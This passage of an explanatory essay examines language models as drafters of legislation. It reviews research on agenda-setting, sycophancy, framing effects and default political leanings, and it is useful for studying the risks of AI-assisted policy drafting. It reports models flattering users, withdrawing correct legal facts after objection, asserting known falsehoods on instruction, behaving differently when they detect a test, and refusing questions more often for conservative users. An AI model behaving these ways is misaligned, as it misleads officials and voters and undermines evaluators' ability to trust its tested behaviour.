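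The students learned to leave people out. In the last five rounds of bargaining under the closed rule, 65% of proposals gave two members $2 or less between them. Only 4% did so under the open rule, where those two members might have had a chance to amend the proposal.

Frechette and colleagues acknowledge that students dividing small sums are not legislators, and the formulas clearly overstate what a proposer can take from people who insist on a fair share. But the students could see every share on a blackboard, while a councillor reading an ordinance cannot so easily see who loses from a definition on page 12 and may not know there is anything to refuse. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to votes on plain sums of money than to votes on long legal texts.

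### What faster drafting changes

Ali and colleagues calculate the number of rounds as the time left before the deadline divided by the time each round takes. Britz and Gersbach note that voting is quick, but proposals and amendments take time because someone has to write text that is legally sound and doesn't contradict other laws. A language model speeds up this writing.

Suppose a council has 20 days left, its lawyers need 5 days for each new text, and its rules require 5 days' notice before each vote. The council has time for two rounds. If a model and a lawyer can produce each text in half a day, it has time for three, and in the four-policy example the third round takes the setter from x to w. The notice period then takes up most of each round, so even instant drafting would allow only four. Negotiation also takes time. Forming a German government has taken between one and six months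 since 1990, and writing the text was probably not the main cause.

Fast drafting strengthens a setter whom nobody can replace, but it weakens one who must hand over after a failed vote, because members lose less by rejecting a draft when a new one can be written quickly. With 51 members under the closed rule, the proposer keeps about 75% of the prize if each round of delay halves its value, and 51% if delay barely reduces it. Fast drafting also makes the open rule less wasteful, since six rounds of amendment do little harm if each takes an afternoon.

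Models also make it easy to write long bills that cover many issues, which makes real decisions more like the ones an agenda setter can manipulate. But the setter must still find a package that a majority prefers to the previous one and keep others from rewriting it. Legislatures often help with the latter by restricting amendments. In the US House of Representatives, 15% of bills came with some restriction on amendments in 1977–78, and 66% did in 1991–92, according to figures that Frechette and colleagues cite.

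Free amendment on a single issue has the opposite effect. Members will amend any draft of the congestion charge to the median member's 5 euros, whether the prompter wanted 9 or 1. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015), in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, found that giving the minority party's leader even one chance to amend the majority's bill produced markedly more moderate outcomes than a closed rule.

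The prompter may keep one advantage, the ability to withhold a draft when nobody else can raise the subject. A prompter who wants a charge of 1 euro will then do better to send the council nothing and leave the current charge of 2 or 4 euros in place, because others would amend any draft to 5 euros.

A full ordinance gives the prompt writer more room to influence the outcome than a single number does. Members who have settled on 5 euros may still disagree about hours and exemptions, and on those questions majorities can cycle, with each version losing to some other version. An early draft then gives its writer little control if others can rewrite it before the final vote. Writing the prompt gives the most control to someone who can revise the draft after every vote, writes the last version before a fixed deadline, and works under rules that stop anyone else from changing it.

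## Does the model side with the person prompting it?

The right to propose gives a prompter more influence if the draft reflects what they want. If a model wrote the same congestion ordinance for everyone, the prompter would decide little more than when to send it. One way to measure how much models adapt to the prompter is to ask the same question each time and change only what the model is told about the person asking.

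If an official who wants a charge of 9 euros types "Write the strongest case for 9 euros" and the model writes it, the model is following an instruction. If the official instead asks what a fair charge would be, mentions years of campaigning against traffic, and gets a higher figure than a motorist asking the same question would, the model is leaning towards a view it has inferred. In a third case, the official asks whether the law allows a charge of 9 euros, and the model correctly answers that the limit is 8. If the official replies "I don't think so" and the model takes its answer back, the model is giving way to the objection.

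Leaning and giving way are forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Obeying is not sycophancy, because an official who orders a one-sided argument knows it is one-sided, whereas an official who asked an open question may believe they have received independent advice, and may say so to a committee. A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied a new fact isn't being sycophantic either.

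Obedience and sycophancy can conflict when a model's instructions require it to disagree with its user. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that researchers had set up to favour either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. As instructed, the pro-Harris chatbot argued with likely Trump voters, and it moved them towards Harris in about six minutes.

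A prompter usually gains from all three behaviours, but sycophancy can hurt them. In the earlier example of an uncertain setter, the prompter did best by proposing a charge of 6 euros. If a model agreed with the prompter's hunch that 8 would pass, and the prompter believed it, the average outcome would fall to 5.

### How training can reward agreement

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that models often repeat a user's preferred answer, and found evidence that training on human feedback can make this worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that, in such feedback, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities.

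Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild human preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in a model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. In the most common version, raters are expected to pick an answer that scores d points more than its rival with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). So if 73% of raters' choices favor the answer that agrees with the user, agreement is worth about 1 point.

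The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the chance of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a share p of the model's answers agreed with the user before this training, and agreement is worth d points. If the answers differ in no other way that affects the score, the share afterwards is

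p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p)

With p at 40% and d at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 64% if β is 1 and to 83% if β is 2. Even if raters have a much weaker preference, choosing agreement only 55% of the time, the share still rises to about 65% if β is 5.

The model can learn to agree with whoever is asking even if the raters don't favour one side of politics. This happens if they reward agreement both with drivers who oppose the charge and with cyclists who support it. Balancing the topics in the training data would not remove the problem.

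The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with the user at first. The same training that raised agreement from 40% to 64% would raise it from 2% to only 5%. A model that almost always states a fact correctly is therefore harder to shift than one whose answers are mixed. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, but the same arithmetic applies to policy preferences. The effect may well be stronger there, because many policy questions have no correct answer for raters to prefer instead.

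Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistake to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and did so slightly more often after a challenge.

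The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward model favoured correction. Human feedback can therefore also train a model to correct people, and by this measure it does so on most factual questions.

A prompter can produce the same effect by choosing among drafts. The official in the scooter example ran one request five times and kept the version that looked best, in effect using their own taste as the reward model. Even if the model ignores who the official is, if 40% of its drafts favour the official's position, the chance that at least one of five does is 92%.

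Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement during training, just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and it depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at a view. If a cyclist wants a higher charge, the penalty would not stop a model from recommending one, because that preference is not a factual error.

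### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, although OpenAI called its assessment early and did not blame the ratings alone.

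The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release.

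A government office could repeat OpenAI's mistake if it chose a drafting tool based on staff satisfaction, because staff are likely to be pleased with a tool that agrees with them.

### When the model knows who is asking

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on political questions in *Framing the Narrative*. They took questions on subjects such as immigration, climate policy and health care, largely from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Before each question, they gave the model one of 2,700 short biographies of the user, which varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The model answered on a five-point scale.

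All the models in the analysis moved towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between the answers given to liberals and to conservatives was 0.61 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, it ranged from 0.83 for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. These gaps are 15% to 37% of the scale's full range. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

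These were multiple-choice answers, but a drafter needs prose. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write up to 200 words about invented policy news. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy projects by 22% and compliance costs for manufacturers by 12%. Some prompts included the user's opinion of the news. Others described only the kind of voter the user was, using Pew Research Center categories such as "Committed Conservatives". Three language models, two of which were among the 13, then scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

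All 13 models shifted towards the position they inferred from the voter description, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one signal tended to respond least to the other:

| Model | Difference between answers to right-wing and left-wing users, voter description only | Difference between answers to right-wing and left-wing opinions, no description |
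|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion, leaning left if a user argued for the right. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look resistant to sycophancy, even though it was among the models most affected by the voter description.

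A model that leans towards the user's type of voter can favour the party line over the user's own view. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A conservative councillor who wanted a higher congestion charge might therefore get help towards the opposite policy.

Fu and colleagues also checked how the answers became one-sided. When the user gave an opinion, the share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. With only a voter description, those shares were 20% and 30%. Missing arguments matter more than tone in a policy paper because readers may never learn that the arguments exist.

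The exact scores deserve some caution. On a sample of 100 answers, the model judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). Prompts that described the user also told the model that it was writing an analysis for that person. A model could reasonably take this as a request to tailor the analysis, so some of the measured leaning may come from following instructions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers, which need no judge, moved in the same direction.

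Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared how much attention chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to different issues, candidates and parties in Norway's 2025 election. Such attention can influence what people think about, which communication researchers call agenda-setting. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) traces this research tradition to work by McCombs and Shaw in 1972. In the bargaining models, by contrast, an agenda setter decides what people vote on.

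When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news media, but spread their attention more evenly across the major parties. When a query mentioned the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots significantly shifted their focus to a different set of issues and parties. Geiß also ran a small voter survey and concluded that the effect on the election was small, because few people used chatbots to ask about it and most of those who did asked ordinary questions. Officials are in a different position, since their requests naturally mention their office and aims.

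Some of the shift in Norway may have been useful. A fisherman who asks about the election probably wants to hear about fishing policy. The same choice of topics would be a problem in a briefing for a whole committee, because it would present the fisherman's priorities as the country's.

Models don't always follow the user. In October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested chatbots as voting advisers. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Their advice was poor because they responded too little to what users wanted.

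Other models decline to answer some questions. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the questions that came with a biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59%, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the biography suggested the person was conservative. If a drafting tool behaved like this, conservative prompters would have more trouble getting a draft.

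### Are newer models better?

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness on requests from opposing political sides, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of these requests, down from 5.1%. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

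These scores mostly show that the models serve both sides equally well. Mythos 5.1 improved partly because it handled requests to persuade readers of a political position more evenly. A model could score perfectly by writing an excellent one-sided brief for anyone who asks. That is fair to prompters as a group, but it doesn't reduce the power of the person whose draft goes to a vote.

Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false. This is closer to obedience than to sycophancy, but a reader of the resulting text would still get a false claim.

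The tests will also understate how sycophantic models are in everyday work if models are less sycophantic when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, a later model. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, analysts found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

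The comparison by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues does not show steady progress either. The two recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI leaned less than the open-weight ones, but Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) leaned more than Command A (2025). The maker and its training methods probably matter more than the release date.

### What does a drafter owe an elected official?

Some of this behaviour is arguably what a drafter should do. An elected councillor has a better claim to decide what a bill is for than the company that trained the model. A legislative lawyer who drafts a bill they oppose is doing their job properly. If a model resisted every councillor whose aims differed from its usual answers, it would take power from people voters can remove.

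This is a good defence of obedience. It also justifies some leaning, because a trusted aide who knows that a councillor cares about small shops will think of an exemption for delivery vans without being told. But the aide knows the councillor personally and can explain why the exemption is there. A model that infers a preference from a party label may get it wrong, as Kimi K2.5 did, and the councillor may not notice that it made a choice.

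The defence doesn't cover giving way on facts or law. A councillor who wants a cap on scooter licences needs to know that the last cap went to court, and is worse off if the model drops the point after one objection. A model serving the councillor faithfully would give the warning, then draft the cap if the councillor still wants it. A fair test of a drafting tool would therefore score the warning and the draft separately, since failing to warn and refusing to draft are different faults.

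The argument also depends on the prompter being the office-holder. The prompter may be an intern or a lobbyist, and the model usually has only their word for who they are. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. If a junior official writes the prompts, a model that favours its user may favour that official's views over those of the elected superior.

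Sycophancy might also make officials less willing to consult other people. Fu and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues' 2026 *Science* paper on personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. But advice about private life differs from legislation, and a councillor has colleagues and opponents who will object without being asked.

### Sycophancy in a full-length draft

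None of these experiments measured sycophancy in a complete bill or regulation. The longest answers in Fu and colleagues' study were 200 words, whereas an ordinance may run to dozens of pages and contain hundreds of small choices. Sycophancy could be stronger in a full draft, because a definition or an exemption can favour one side without sounding political. It could also be weaker, because models may copy much of the text from existing laws regardless of who is asking.

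A fairly simple test would be to give a model the same instructions for a congestion ordinance many times, changing only whether the user is described as a member of a motorists' association or a clean-air group. Lawyers who didn't know which user each draft was written for could then record its charge, hours, exemptions and fines. If the drafts differed no more between the two groups than within them, the model would not be favoring the user's side in any way that matters to the vote.

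The experiment would also need to cover long conversations. Fu and colleagues and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested single exchanges, but an official may revise a draft with a model over several days, objecting to one clause after another. Fu and colleagues expect sycophancy to be stronger when a model can accommodate a user gradually. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly. If an official has used the same account for a year, the model may favour their views even when the prompt doesn't state them.

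## Does the wording of the request change the policy in the draft?

The wording of a question can change people's choices, even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with the certain programme described as one in which 400 people would die. Only 22% chose it.

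Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to people caring less about each further gain or loss than about the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain programme. But 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people would rather gamble on nobody dying. University faculty and physicians reversed their choices in the same way.

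Wording also affects politicians' choices. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested the disease problem on members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Of the 154 members, 41% chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, and 80% when they described lives lost, according to the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*. Among 1,557 citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen) found the same kind of effect among 440 local politicians in the United States. An official can therefore pick up a frame without noticing and type it into a prompt.

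Many language models show the same pattern, some more strongly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on four problems of this kind. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the wording described losses. The gap was 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students and 39 among the members of parliament, although the problems were not identical.

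The gap usually shrank when the models could first read more about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 once it could read four short cards about things like cost and reliability, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so their content may explain part of the change. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the frame did not affect reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An official who attaches long documents to a prompt, or uses a reasoning model, may therefore see less of this effect.

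Other kinds of wording can have larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) described the same vote to 82 models in two ways that the researchers consider logically equivalent. The models chose one of the two options 4.3% of the time under the first description and 68.8% under the second.

### Three ways to frame a draft

All these experiments offer a choice between two fixed options, whereas a drafter has to write the options. A prompt can frame a draft through loaded words, its account of the problem, or the options it lists. The table applies each of these to the congestion charge. Its clauses are illustrative guesses, not output from a model.

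| Frame | Prompt | Clauses it might lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | "Draft an ordinance to make car commuters pay their fair share." | A high charge, few exemptions, and a preamble about the costs that drivers impose on others |
| Definition of the problem | "The air in the centre breaks the legal limit. Draft an ordinance to fix this." | Rates that rise with a vehicle's emissions, no charge for electric cars, and charging by night as well as by day |
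| List of options | "Draft an ordinance with a daily charge of 7, 8 or 9 euros." | A flat charge of about 8 euros, and nothing about bus lanes, parking or leaving things as they are |

Loaded words come closest to a framing effect in the strict sense, because a neutral prompt could ask for the same ordinance. Naming a different problem or different options changes the task, so a different draft isn't an error by the model. But the prompter still gains influence, and reviewers who see only the ordinance may not know which problem or options the prompter started from.

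### Loaded words

Besides describing the user, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the vocabulary of their political questions. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants", with the rest of the question unchanged. Across ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, shifting toward the side that favours the term used. Changing the vocabulary reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, but only 4.2% for closed ones.

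Word choice can matter more in a bill than in an essay. If a prompt asks for a charge on "polluting" cars, the ordinance has to define "polluting", and that definition determines who pays.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests a wider range of wording, with about 500 questions covering 100 topics in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. Another model scored each answer for bias from 0 to 1, based on signs such as one-sided coverage and language that amplified the user's slant.

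Answers stayed close to neutral when questions were neutral or slightly slanted, but became moderately biased when questions were charged. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

These results are mildly reassuring, because most officials probably write in a fairly dry style. But the test does not penalise one-sided coverage if the user asked for it, and an official who orders a bill for a particular policy has more or less asked for that. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political questions, but such questions are surely more common in a legislator's office.

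### What the prompt says the problem is

Carol Bacchi, a scholar of public policy, argues that every policy contains an account of the problem it addresses, and that analysts should identify and question that account. For example, exempting electric cars from a congestion charge makes sense if the problem is dirty air. But an electric car takes up as much road as any other car, so a prompt about slow buses would more naturally lead to a rush-hour charge on all cars.

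In July 2026, Bacchi published an exchange with ChatGPT about a Chinese education policy on students' "core competencies". She had asked it to apply her method, which requires analysts to question their own assumptions as well. ChatGPT said the policy could plausibly be either a way of governing students, teachers and schools, or an attempt to reconcile Chinese traditions, global reforms and dissatisfaction with rote learning. Bacchi then asked whether this answer ignored the political dimension. ChatGPT agreed that the criticism was fair and wrote a new version in which the policy was not a neutral correction to exam-oriented schooling. Bacchi concluded that "what is reported reflects what is asked", and that a balanced answer can itself be a political stance.

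However, the exchange is weak evidence about problem definition. Bacchi's follow-up question made her own view clear, so ChatGPT may have agreed with her out of sycophancy. To check, Bacchi could have started a new conversation and objected from the other side, perhaps by asking whether the analysis exaggerated the politics. If ChatGPT had agreed with that too, the exchange would show little about how a prompt defines a problem.

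Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found firmer evidence by building opposing assumptions into their questions, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth. The answers differed by an average of 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 for loaded words. Some of the 1.14-point difference may not reflect a change of policy. Immigration can both strain services and help growth, so answers that accept each assumption can be consistent with each other, but the scoring would still record a difference.

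Officials can also build assumptions into a question without any political aim. When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, he asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were adopting AI so slowly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* His question assumed that adoption was slow, and a policy based on the answer would probably try to speed it up. A better adviser might first ask whether adoption is slow, or whether the businesses have good reasons to wait. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions with built-in assumptions, some of them false, about law, medicine, finance and robotics. It found that a model could have high average accuracy but almost no robustness to combinations of these framings.

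AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to reply to two emails about AI regulation from the offices of two German politicians, one centre-left and one centre-right. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the centre-right office that it favoured caution, with "medium confidence" each time.

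AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the first email was about large firms entrenching their power and the second about the cost of complying with rules, so that difference may have caused some or all of the reversal. Similar changes made no difference in other tests, and AlgorithmWatch does not claim to know how common such reversals are. It supports existing advice that officials try several prompts for each task.

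### Which options the prompt lists

Naming an option can have as much effect as arguing for it. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had language models play governments, companies and other parties to AI policy, who made proposals to one another. They then replayed 121 cases in which the recipient had accepted a proposal, changing only what the recipient read about it:

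| What the recipient read | How often it adopted the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The proposer's full pitch | 35.5% |
| Only the action, named as an available option | 40.5% |

The difference between the full pitch and the bare mention could easily be due to chance. Le and colleagues conclude that the proposals worked by presenting an option rather than by persuading the recipient. If this also holds for drafting, an official may only need to mention a licensing scheme in the prompt, without arguing for it.

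These percentages probably overstate the usual effect, because the replay included only proposals that had already succeeded once. All the recipients ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3, and they were choosing actions for a simulated party, not drafting laws. Few recipients chose the action unprompted, which is unsurprising because they could have chosen almost anything.

In the same study, the instructions changed which alliances formed in a simulation of American controls on chip exports. By default, none of the 77 alliances linked American and Chinese parties. When the parties were asked to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 alliances did. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

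A suggested figure can also influence the result. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), models played two games about shared resources, and their choices moved towards a value the researchers had filled in beforehand. The effect was weaker when the wording merely permitted the value, and stronger when the model could choose in finer steps. But a model could follow the value under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. An official who types "a charge of, say, 9 euros" may therefore pull the draft towards 9, though how far is hard to predict.

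People are susceptible to the presentation of options too. Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians stuck to options labelled as the status quo more than other people did. Tversky and Kahneman showed that splitting a decision in two can also lead people astray. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

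Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it wins more and loses less, yet only 3% chose it. When the researchers showed another group the combined results, everyone chose the better pair. Similarly, an official who asks for the charge in one prompt and the exemptions in another could end up with a combination that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

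### When wording has less effect

An official can also tell the model which side to take. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably this works. They collected 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as for an essay or a blog post, from real chatbot conversations. They combined these with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 political issues, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This produced about 2.49 million prompts, and they ran roughly a quarter of them on eight models. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then classified the stance of each text.

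GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions most often, writing consistently positive texts on 79% of issues when asked to and consistently negative ones on 93%. The two models that followed them least often did so on about 58% of issues. Some failures are welcome, because 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini failed to be consistently positive on 45 issues, so at least 20 of its failures were on other topics.

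GPT-4o-mini often mentioned the other side even when it took the requested one. On 77 issues its positive texts typically included some drawbacks, and on 86 its negative texts included some benefits. These counterarguments give the prompter a chance to reconsider, but reviewers will see them only if the prompter leaves them in.

The models also had leanings of their own. With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini still wrote consistently positive or negative texts on 111 issues, such as favouring cuts to carbon emissions. The stronger its default stance on an issue, the harder it was to get a text for the other side. An official who wants to loosen emissions rules may therefore need a more forceful prompt than one who wants to tighten them. All eight models had similar leanings, so switching between them would have made little difference. Röttger and colleagues tested them in November 2024, and current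 models may lean differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how well models serve opposing sides. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for persuasive essays for and against a policy. Four of the six models scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. As with Anthropic's later scores, a high score means that both sides get similar help, so a model can score well even if the wording of a request strongly affects the draft.

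The same test also measured how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which is a better indicator of whether a prompter gets a one-sided draft. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, but in only 46% of its answers.

The scores also depend on the grader's standard for helpfulness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, a failure that an official who needed a bill would notice.

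### Testing the clauses

Most of these experiments measure which side a short text takes, which is weak evidence of what a law would do. Two ordinances can both support a congestion charge, but one might set it at 2 euros and the other at 9. A loaded prompt might also change only the preamble and not the operative clauses, which are the parts with legal force.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* comes closer to real legislation. It compared models' reasoning about 15 Romanian law proposals with the official reasons, and the best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for similarity in meaning. The study found that invented content was a bigger problem than consistent ideological bias. But agreeing with the official reasons for a law is a different task from writing its clauses.

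Researchers could adapt the congestion-ordinance test proposed for sycophancy by varying only the frame of the request and keeping the topic, the facts, the existing law and the description of the user constant. The prompt could refer to "drivers" or "polluters", name slow traffic or dirty air as the problem, and include or omit bus lanes from a list of options. These three choices give eight prompts. If a model wrote 50 ordinances from each, every comparison, such as "drivers" against "polluters", would have 200 drafts on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in how often a clause appears.

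As before, the lawyers recording each draft's terms should not know its prompt, so somebody else should first remove the preambles, which might reveal it. The lawyers could also apply every ordinance to the same fictional drivers and calculate what each would pay in a year. A nurse who drives in for 200 night shifts would pay nothing under a rush-hour charge, but 1,000 euros under a round-the-clock charge of 5 euros. This would show differences that are easy to miss in the text, such as a definition that brings one more type of van into the scheme.

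The prompts should resemble what officials type, but governments rarely disclose this. AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government released seven of Kyle's questions to New Scientist, then rejected requests for longer lists of officials' questions as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry replied that its minister had not used chatbots in his official role, although he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

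Researchers should also give the eight prompts to human legislative drafters. A lawyer told to deal with dirty air would probably exempt electric cars too. If the wording changed the lawyers' clauses as much as the model's, using a model would not make the wording more influential.

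## Who else steers the draft besides the person prompting?

A prompt leaves much of a draft open, and the model fills in the rest. *IssueBench* showed that models often take a side even when the prompt is worded neutrally. If these default leanings usually outweigh the prompt, the people who build and configure the tool have more power over policy than the official who writes the prompt.

Four layers shape a draft, in this order:

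| Layer | Who controls it | What it affects | Can the prompter see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that makes the model | Every draft from that model | Only through its effects |
| System prompt | That company, or the agency that deploys the tool | Every draft from that tool | Often not |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever runs the database or search tool | Drafts on the subjects it covers | Yes, if the tool lists its sources |
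| The prompt | The prompter | One draft | Yes |

### Defaults from training

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* whether models change the opinion in a text when asked only to help with the writing. They asked nine models to turn human-written sentences into social media posts, or to improve human-written posts, on 13 contested topics such as abortion, nuclear energy and the minimum wage. They also instructed the models, in the system prompt, to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

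The models shifted the opinions anyway, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. The shift was statistically significant for all but a few combinations of model and topic. As in *IssueBench*, models from different companies had largely similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, made posts more favourable on every subject in one set except atheism. That set included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shifts aren't simply a left-wing lean, and some of the effect may just be a habit of sounding positive. The opinions that models expressed when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they changed other people's texts. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but made posts less favourable. An agency that checks a drafting tool by asking for its political views could therefore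 miss the biases that affect its drafts.

Small shifts can add up when people keep reading one another's edited posts. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and the opinions they see others express. The AI moves each expressed opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single edit multiplied by

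(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

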